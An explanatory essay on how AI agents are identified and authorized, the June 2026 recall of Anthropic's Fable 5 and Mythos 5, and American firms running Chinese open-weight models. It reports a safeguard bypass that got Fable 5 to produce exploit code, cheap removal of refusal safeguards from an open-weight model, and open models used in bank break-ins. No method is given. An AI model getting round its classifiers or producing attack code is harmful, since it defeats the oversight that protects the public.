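Showing whom an agent acts for requires someone to vouch for the link between the person and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes doing this with three tokens that extend OAuth and a related sign-in standard, OpenID Connect. The first token identifies the user and comes from a service where the user already has an account, such as the one behind a "sign in with" button. The second describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and records what the user has allowed the agent to do and for how long.

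For the shoes, the delegation token might allow one purchase of up to 120 dollars before midnight. If the agent tries to spend 300 dollars, the store can refuse. If it spends 110 dollars and the shopper later denies having asked for shoes, the store has signed evidence that the shopper authorized a purchase of that size. South and colleagues also suggest letting people state limits in ordinary language, which software translates into formal permissions. That translation is a weak point, because the store can verify that a token is genuine but not that it matches what the shopper meant.

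*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024), a companion to the same group's visibility proposal, is more about finding the right agent after something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and attach information like that on an agent card. They compare this to aircraft, where an investigator needs to know about the particular Boeing 747 as well as the model. A store could use an ID to find out which session placed the duplicate orders. They consider IDs most worthwhile where agents can do a lot of damage, for example by moving money or contacting people.

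| | User-agent string | Signed request | Delegation token with agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is this an agent?** | Unverified claim | Yes, if the operator keeps the key for agents | Yes |
| **Which software is it?** | Unverified claim | Only with separate keys or a signed label | Yes, and possibly which instance |
| **Who operates it?** | Unverified claim | Whoever controls the key's website | Yes, if the ID names the operator |
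| **For whom does it act?** | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, by name or pseudonym |

None of the three methods helps much with an agent that sends no identification. A request without a signature could come from a person, an honest agent whose developer never added signing, or a fraudster.

### Standards work in late 2026

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that agent identity was a recurring theme when the IETF met in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan, a digital identity specialist, describes discussions in the group responsible for OAuth, in a group that works on identifying software across systems, and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. The IETF uses such sessions to judge whether a subject is ready for formal work, so a standard for the whole delegation chain is probably some way off.

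OAuth gives each application a client identifier, but Flanagan observes that people have often been vague about whether this identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. The difference matters more now that an agent can start a second agent to do part of a task. A store dealing with the second agent might need to know what software it is, which agent started it, who the original user is, or only that it has permission to buy shoes. Flanagan expects that deciding what to reveal in each case will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms.

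The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused on applying existing standards. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a demonstration project and asked for advice on how organizations should identify agents, delegate authority to them and log their actions. The paper mainly covers agents within organizations, which can usually decide what credentials their own agents carry. Amazon's problem is harder because the store, the agent's developer and the shopper may not have agreed on which identifiers to trust.

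### The case against compulsory identification

A website that can recognize a rival's agent can also shut it out. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see those ads. Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested "Buy For Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon told automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away.

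The Muse dispute suggests that this fear is well founded. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, but it had also asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether, so identifying itself would probably not have kept Muse on the site. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The argument is fair for a small restaurant, whose customers can eat elsewhere, but less so for a store as large as Amazon.

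Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, makes the broadest version of the argument. Airlines already use AI to set prices, and social networks use it to hold people's attention. Boulos thinks an agent loyal to the user could restore some balance by comparing fares or filtering a feed. Platforms can prevent this by blocking the agent, and Boulos argues that antitrust law is a poor remedy because most platforms do so, not just monopolies. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that builds agents and would benefit from a right of access. Regardless of that interest, if websites block agents that identify themselves and miss the ones that don't, a rule requiring identification penalizes the developers who obey it.

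Identifying agents can also expose the people who use them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal the medical condition, the budget and the interview, while ordinary web tracking might show only visits to some airline sites. If the agent carried the same identifier everywhere, companies could connect what it asked an airline with what it asked a pharmacy.

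Even an agent's name can reveal something about its user. Flanagan mentions people who need an agent because a disability makes websites hard to use. If a developer makes an agent specifically for blind users, a store that learns the agent's name also learns something about the customer's health.

### Identifiers with conditions

The exclusion argument is strong against only requiring agents to identify themselves, but weaker if the law or the market gives agents something in return. As *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) explains, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas argue that users should have a right to deploy an agent if it works through their own browser and credentials, acts only at their direction, identifies itself as an agent acting for a specific user, and collects no more data than the transaction needs. A store could then treat a dishonest agent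 differently, but could not reject an honest one merely for being an agent.

Rinehart thinks it is too early to require this, because such a right would override private contracts and could force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled on standards. It would also treat agents like human shoppers, though one person can run thousands of agents at once and a human travel agent has legal duties that software lacks. The point about numbers is sound, but it is a reason for agents to identify themselves, because a store can limit each operator or customer to a reasonable rate only if it can tell them apart.

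Rinehart reports that eBay bans agents that buy on a user's behalf, that Shopify allows them if a person reviews the purchase, and that most retailers have not imposed a ban like eBay's. A store that depends on other sites to send it customers has more to gain from admitting agents than Amazon does, so competition may protect agents' access to smaller stores better than to the largest ones.

The best reply to the privacy objection is that agents should reveal only what a website needs to know. As Flanagan notes, a service can confirm that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. A weather site may need no identifier at all. A store that wants to limit traffic needs to know who operates the agent, and a wine merchant needs to know that the customer is an adult.

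One technique for this uses the same kind of hash as a tamper-evident log. An issuer, such as a bank, puts the shopper's name, address, adult status and spending limit in a credential. The issuer adds a different secret random value to each item, hashes each one, and signs the list of hashes. The agent gives the wine merchant the signed list with only the adult status and its random value. The merchant hashes those two together, finds the result in the list, and knows that the bank vouched for the shopper's adult status. The random values stop the merchant from guessing the other items from their hashes.

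Two websites that receive the same signed list can still link the visits, so the issuer has to supply a fresh credential for each site. The shopper also has to give the merchant a delivery address and some way to pay. Selective disclosure therefore protects people best while their agents are searching and comparing, which is when much of the sensitive information in Flanagan's example would come out.

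An investigator could still identify a user whose name is hidden from the store. The agent could use a different pseudonym at each site, while its operator kept a private record of which user each pseudonym belonged to and disclosed it only under a court order. This works only if the operator keeps good records and a court can compel it to disclose them.

### Why identity is hard to add later

A website gains little from identifiers while only a few agents carry them. Suppose a store receives 1,000 visits a day from honest agents and 50 from fraudulent ones that never sign their requests. If 10 per cent of the honest visits are signed, a rule against unsigned agents blocks 900 honest visits to stop 50 fraudulent ones, and the store would be foolish to adopt it. If 95 per cent are signed, the same rule blocks only 50 honest visits, and the store might well adopt it.

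The example assumes that the store can tell unsigned agents from people, who don't sign their requests either. Amazon says it needed new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic. A store can avoid some of this work by asking for a signature or extra confirmation only at risky steps, such as a large order to a new address. But if few agents can sign, nearly every customer who uses an agent will have to give the extra confirmation at those steps.

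Developers have the same reason to wait. The first to add signatures pay for the work and make their agents easier to block, but gain little until websites reward signed requests. Large websites could give developers a reason to go first by promising better access to agents that identify themselves. A legislature could instead set a date from which all commercial agents must identify themselves, ideally with some protection against arbitrary blocking.

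A judge can infer little from an agent sending Chrome's user-agent string as long as many legitimate agents do the same. Once most honest agents identify themselves, a developer who leaves the identifier out will have to explain why.

Identifiers, like log fields, can't be filled in afterwards. If Amazon's description of Comet is right, Amazon's ordinary request logs record the agent's visits only as Chrome. If a customer disputes an order from that period, Amazon might guess from the timing of the clicks that an agent placed it. Perplexity's records, if it kept them, could confirm this, but Amazon would first have to suspect Comet and then obtain the records from Perplexity, either voluntarily or by court order.

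## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. Agents built on these models, including those that only Americans used, stopped working within hours unless they could switch to another model.

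### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a few trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work.

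Fable 5's protections include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for potentially harmful security work. When a classifier blocks Fable 5, an older and weaker model called Opus answers instead. Early data showed at least 95 per cent of sessions never used this fallback, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, then raised it with the treasury secretary. Jassy stressed that the concern applied to every leading developer's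 models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials over the next day, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

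According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and the company faced civil and criminal penalties for doing so without one. The requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees but not to Americans.

### How one company can stop every agent

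A provider withdraws a hosted model by rejecting requests that name it. The harness of the online shop's refund agent then receives an error message instead of a tool call. The shop doesn't have to install or agree to anything, and it can't refuse the withdrawal.

This works even when nobody at the shop remembers which model the agent uses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for requests to the two models inside internal tools and autonomous agents, especially where software automatically adopts the newest model. It also advised them to check whether other suppliers were still routing requests to a suspended model. Customers could reach Fable 5 directly or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so a complete withdrawal had to cover those services too.

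A recall leaves the harness and its credentials working. Anthropic left Opus 4.8 available throughout, and a harness with an automatic fallback could have switched to it within seconds. That is acceptable if the worry is Fable 5's skill at hacking, because a weaker model is less skilled at it. A recall would help little if the worry were a badly designed refund agent with an administrator's payment key. An agent that loses its model halfway through a task may also leave work unfinished, such as a refund that was paid but not recorded, so a harness needs to save enough of its state for a person or another model to finish the task.

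Anthropic could reverse the withdrawal because it had stopped serving the models but kept their weights. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Every user got the new safeguard at once. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

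For an auditor, Fable 5 in July was therefore a different system from Fable 5 in June, although it had the same name. An investigator who reran a June task in July might get a different result because a classifier intervened, and a log that recorded only the model's name would not show why. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that, days after the return, some users complained that the model's performance had degraded. Users of hosted weights can measure such a change but can't inspect the model or its classifiers to find the cause.

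### Cutting off less than a whole model

A provider can also block one account, one kind of request or one group of users. Each option depends on different information.

| What the provider blocks | What it has to know | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One account | What that account has been doing | Part of Anthropic's ordinary defences |
| One kind of request | How to recognise the request | The new classifier, from July 1 |
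| Organizations not on a list | Which organization each user belongs to | The partial return of Mythos 5, from June 26 |
| People of certain nationalities | The citizenship or residence status of every user | What the government ordered on June 12 |
| The whole model | Nothing about its users | What Anthropic did on June 12 |

Blocking an account harms the fewest innocent people, but the provider has to catch the misuse first, and the culprit can open another account. Account blocking also depends on records, which is partly why Anthropic required that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days. Blocking one kind of request covers everyone, including people the provider has never suspected, but the provider has to build and test the block, and people may find wordings that it misses.

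Withdrawing the whole model needs no such preparation, which makes it most useful in the first hours after somebody finds a serious fault, when nobody yet knows which users or requests are dangerous. But it also stops all the harmless work, so the case for it weakens once a narrower block is ready.

### What Anthropic knew about its users

Anthropic's explanation for cutting off everyone became more specific. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, says only that the company had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On June 30 Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The lack of notice mattered too, because with a month's notice the company could perhaps have asked customers for proof of citizenship.

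The explanation is plausible even though it comes from Anthropic. The restriction covered people who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. An IP address suggests where a user is and a payment card suggests where they bank, but a Canadian engineer in Seattle may have a local IP address and a US card, just as an American would.

Agents make the problem harder because the account usually belongs to a company. Legion LegalTech is an American software company in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Checking the nationality of Anthropic's customer would not have caught those developers. To apply the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed to know who started each delegation chain, and a request from a harness need not include that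 information. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, written for law firms, pointed out that global firms might have to decide which staff could use which tools by citizenship rather than by role.

Anthropic had to take even Mythos 5 offline, because it knew which vetted organizations used the model but not the citizenship of their employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved companies and agencies at more than 100. Access for these customers now depended on which organization a user belonged to, which Anthropic already knew.

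Better identity data would have let most American customers keep their access. A credential with selective disclosure, like one that proves a wine buyer's age, could confirm that a person is a citizen or permanent resident without revealing a name. But such checks would also have made the ban easier to maintain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the government had a reason to settle quickly, because a long shutdown could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. If only foreigners had lost access, the pressure to settle would probably have been weaker and the ban might have lasted longer. Governments will probably use any nationality checks that are built into AI services.

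### The evidence against Fable 5

The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the general public, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a broad way around them eventually. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and acted only after the company refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

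Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, attackers could still get the vulnerabilities and the exploit in Amazon's report from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

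The tests covered only what Amazon had tried, and a skilled attacker might have taken the same technique further. Anthropic was also defending its own product. Its first statement made the problem sound slightly less serious than its later one did, because it mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

The government has published less. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the shutdown looks out of proportion to the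 fault. The government may have known more, but Lutnick's letter gave no reasons that anyone could check.

### A power without a procedure

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for something similar days earlier. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Amodei's proposals included mandatory testing by a qualified third party.

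The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter required no public comment and, according to Kessler, no formal approval from other departments. That speed is defensible in an emergency, but an emergency order could still include written reasons and expire after a few days unless an independent tester confirmed the danger.

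The letter may also have exceeded the department's authority. Export law traditionally covers the transfer of something, such as a chip or source code, but when someone abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay where they are and only text crosses the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain, since the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. According to the essay, this possibility is probably not enough, because the existing rules do not count potential access to a technology as a release of it.

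### What customers lost

Legion sued the government on June 23, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint describes Fable 5 as integral to building and running Legion's platform. This claim is hard to accept in full, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. Legion's argument that it would fall behind competitors during an open-ended suspension is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while evaluating the models, so the order interrupted an ally's safety testing.

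The same recall a year after launch would have done far more damage, because companies would have tuned their agents to the model's behavior and perhaps removed the systems it replaced. Anthropic could switch off an old model as easily as a new one, but its customers would find the loss harder to cope with the longer they had used the model. Collingridge's dilemma therefore still applies to hosted models, though mainly to the people who depend on them.

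### Who controls the switch

Whoever controls the operator can use a central switch, and in June the government had part of that control. Its relations with Anthropic were already hostile. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment, according to Fortune (2026). Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, although Jassy's warning had covered them. But officials had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government probably used the wrong legal tool in a safety dispute and did not intend to cut off Europe. The public record is consistent with either a hasty security decision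 or a grudge, and without a published standard outsiders have little basis for testing either explanation.

The power also gives the government leverage even when unused. Anthropic got its models back after agreeing to look for and report security risks and to work with officials on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed, Cybersecurity News (2026) reports. Kessler told Congress that other companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar actions again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

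A provider could misuse the switch without government involvement, for example by withdrawing a model to push customers onto a more expensive one. A deployer can limit the damage by keeping a second provider ready and testing the agent on both models. This lets the shop keep processing refunds, but it weakens the recall as a safety measure if the second model has the same dangerous ability.

A recall also cannot reach copies that somebody else holds. If thieves had taken the weights of Fable 5 before June 12, Lutnick's letter would have cut off Anthropic's paying customers but left the thieves running the model without its classifiers. Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it, stayed available, and an order to Anthropic could not change that.

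## Chinese open-weight models inside American companies

Airbnb uses modified copies of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer its guests. It runs them on servers in the United States, and Alibaba can't monitor, repair or withdraw them. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every customer reached it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated arrangements like this one for seven months and published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20, 2026. It is a political document, but its details about company practice show fairly clearly how oversight changes when a company holds the weights itself.

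### How the committees worked

The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, in April, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. They call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the cases don't show how many other companies use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages of the committees' 50-page document and found no accusation there that any of the three had broken the law.

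Both chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans. They announced their findings in a press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In its title, the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Some of their evidence is in a classified annex that the public can't check. The Chinese response was no more neutral. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and protectionist.

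The facts about the companies deserve more trust than the chairmen's forecasts because most of those facts come from the companies' own documents and answers. But a company under investigation has a reason to make its use of Chinese models sound limited and easy to end.

### What the companies run

One of Airbnb's Qwen models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

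DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had put 25 families of Chinese models into approved, "non-trivial" use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. One of these models sits inside a larger system, and DoorDash estimated that replacing it could take up to six months. It said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

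Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned of the Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it. Programmers who use Cursor don't have Composer 2's weights. They use it as a hosted model, so Anysphere can monitor it or withdraw it from everyone, but Moonshot can't do either. By publishing the base model's weights, Moonshot gave Anysphere the kind of control over its customers' access that Anthropic has over Fable 5.

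Price explains much of the appeal. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In January 2026 the two had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks, but Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the chunks of text developers charge for) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The committees also found few American alternatives to download. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

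### Why the models are hard to count

A company that uses a hosted model has an account with its provider and receives a bill. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had never paid one. DoorDash must have spent at least $125,000 in total to run its 25 model families, but that money went to computing. At the reported rate, Airbnb's assistant handles about 29 million exchanges a year, none of which would appear in Alibaba's sales figures.

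Download counts are easier to find but nearly as hard to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees report that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. A model downloaded once can serve millions of customers, or an engineer can try it for an afternoon and delete it. Automated software tests may download the same file hundreds of times.

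Researchers can see more of how companies use open models when the companies rent access than when they run the models themselves. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Fortune cited data from the finance company Ramp on business spending on platforms that serve open models. Of Ramp's business customers that bought any AI, 6.1 per cent paid such a platform in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. That figure includes companies that use only American open models, and it would miss a company that runs Qwen on its own machines.

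Modified copies are the hardest to trace. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone. A derivative is a model made by changing another, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An inspector who has a company's weights file can compute its hash and compare it with the original's, as with log entries. A match proves the file is an exact copy. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and changing even one produces an entirely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that the model has a different origin. To establish the model's origin, the inspector would have to compare the weights themselves, study the model's behaviour, or ask the company that built it.

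### What the developer loses and the deployer keeps

Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the original developer can no longer see how the company uses them. This partly benefits Airbnb's guests, since even the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers. But the developer also can't notice someone using the model for fraud, whereas a hosted provider might.

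The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies that other companies run. If researchers find a dangerous fault in Qwen, Alibaba can publish a warning and a corrected version, but each deployer has to hear about it, install the new version and repeat any fine-tuning. If Alibaba deleted Qwen from its website, Airbnb's assistant, which uses Qwen, would keep working.

A company that deploys one of these models can still build whatever controls it wants around it. Airbnb, for example, can log each exchange, pass each tool call through a checkpoint, or switch its assistant off. These controls work the same way whatever model is behind them, so a $100 cap on refunds limits a Chinese model as firmly as an American one.

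A company that deploys an open model can in some respects have better evidence than one that uses a hosted provider. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly freezes a customer's account in March, and a regulator asks about it in September.

| What the regulator wants | Open model on the bank's servers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| The version that ran in March | The bank can keep the weights file and its hash | The provider may have changed the model or its classifiers under the same name |
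| The text going in and out | The bank's log | The bank's log, and perhaps the provider's |
| A repeat of the March run | Possible if the bank also kept the software, settings and inputs | Possible only while the provider offers that exact version |
| A record from somebody else | None for the model | The provider's log, unless the contract rules one out |

If the bank has kept everything in the middle column, the regulator can test whether the model would freeze the account again, and whether slightly different customer details would have changed its decision. A bank that buys a complete hosted agent might have only the final decision and whatever log the supplier agrees to share. The difference is smaller for a bank that runs its own harness around a hosted model, because it can log every tool call itself.

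The last row favours the hosted model. A bank that runs the model, harness and log on its own machines holds the only record of its own conduct, so it should regularly give an outsider a copy of the log's latest hash. Open weights let a diligent bank keep better evidence, but the bank has to set this up itself. A careless deployer may have no records at all, since there is no provider that might have kept some.

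The bank can also test an open model as much as it likes, and measure what happens inside it, without anyone's permission. Researchers cited by the committees found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company could check its own copy by giving it the same programming tasks with and without such topics in the prompt and comparing the number of security flaws in the code. Such tests find only the faults that someone thinks to look for. The committees reasonably warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in behaviour, but this is also true of closed models, which outsiders can examine less thoroughly.

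### Safeguards that users can remove

The security case is strongest when an attacker holds the weights. According to the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier because of that ability, but anyone could download Zhipu's model.

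The model came with safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that it originally refused about 95 per cent of requests, but only 3 to 6 per cent after somebody weakened the safeguards at an estimated cost of $4,400. When the committees wrote to DoorDash in July, the background note in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) described open-weight models as lacking guardrails. The later figures suggest, more precisely, that a determined user can remove the guardrails cheaply. A hosted provider runs its classifiers on its own servers, so an attacker can try to trick them but can't delete them.

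The foreword also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with an open-weight DeepSeek model. Chinese military buyers can use open-weight models just as freely. IANS reports that one military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection, where no outsider could monitor them.

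These examples don't bear much on what Airbnb should do. The committees combine the risk that a legitimate company may rely on a model with hidden faults and the risk that criminals or armies may use a capable one. If Airbnb replaced Qwen, the first risk might shrink, but the attacker in South Korea would still have the DeepSeek model. The committees note that the military wants some of the model families that American companies use, but this is weak evidence against the companies' copies, since armies also use ordinary office software.

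An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments should extend safety reviews to open-weight models and ban those that fail. It points out that users can fine-tune away the safety features of closed models too, so the fact that safeguards can be removed doesn't justify leaving them out. The usual objection, which the article quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that people around the world share published weights "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only those who obey it. This objection is convincing for models that are already public, but weaker against a review before release, when the developer still has the only copy. However, the United States can't require a developer in Beijing to submit to such a review.

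### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telephone network equipment from Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen warn that removing entrenched Chinese models could likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

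Their own evidence from DoorDash supports a much shorter estimate. A company that replaces a model may need only to point its harness at another one and check that the agent still works, whereas a carrier that replaces its equipment has to buy new hardware and send workers to its towers. The commentary *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* argues that companies become locked in through the contracts, connections and business features around a model, because models are easy to exchange. Six months is a long time to spend replacing one embedded model, but DoorDash did not say that the other 24 families would each take as long.

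Some replacements would be harder. A company that has fine-tuned a model on years of support cases would have to fine-tune and test the new one, which would take much longer if it no longer had the training examples. Other software may depend on the old model's exact output format or other behavior. DoorDash could estimate the work only because it knew where its models were. Before November's report, or the earlier disclosure about Composer 2, a Cursor customer might have certified in good faith that it used no Chinese AI.

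The chairmen make this point themselves, and it is the best part of their comparison. A model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, because other companies can rename it and build it into their products. Replacing it in those products also leaves every other copy in existence, whereas the $5 billion programme could remove a piece of equipment from the network for good.

A company also depends less on the supplier of a downloaded model than on the supplier of a hosted one, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions. According to the foreword, some big companies already have to strike their own deal with the developer under newer licences, and the Chinese government has reportedly weighed limits on foreigners' use of the country's best models. A company that lost access to new versions would still have a working model, but the model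 would slowly fall behind and receive no official fixes. That would be less harmful than losing a hosted model overnight, but it could still be a problem if someone discovered a security flaw.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, defends the comparison on different grounds. It describes open weights as a nearly free way for China to sell countries such as Malaysia the more expensive technology that goes with them. This is plausible for a government that also buys Chinese data centres and cloud services, but it fits Airbnb poorly, because Airbnb runs Qwen on American infrastructure.

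### The case for open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from the American technology industry dated July 24, 2026, asks Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely. Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The letter argues that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. Outside researchers can also examine the models and find faults that the developer missed.

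Many of the signatories have money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, though OpenAI, which does, signed later. The letter doesn't mention China. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the letter concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is the main argument against the letter's position.

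The argument about dependence became more persuasive after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another essay in Lawfare reports that the episode damaged trust among AI users worldwide. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls. A central off switch protects the public if whoever controls it acts well, but a foreign hospital or bank cannot guarantee that. If it runs the weights locally, it can keep its agent working while it disputes an order.

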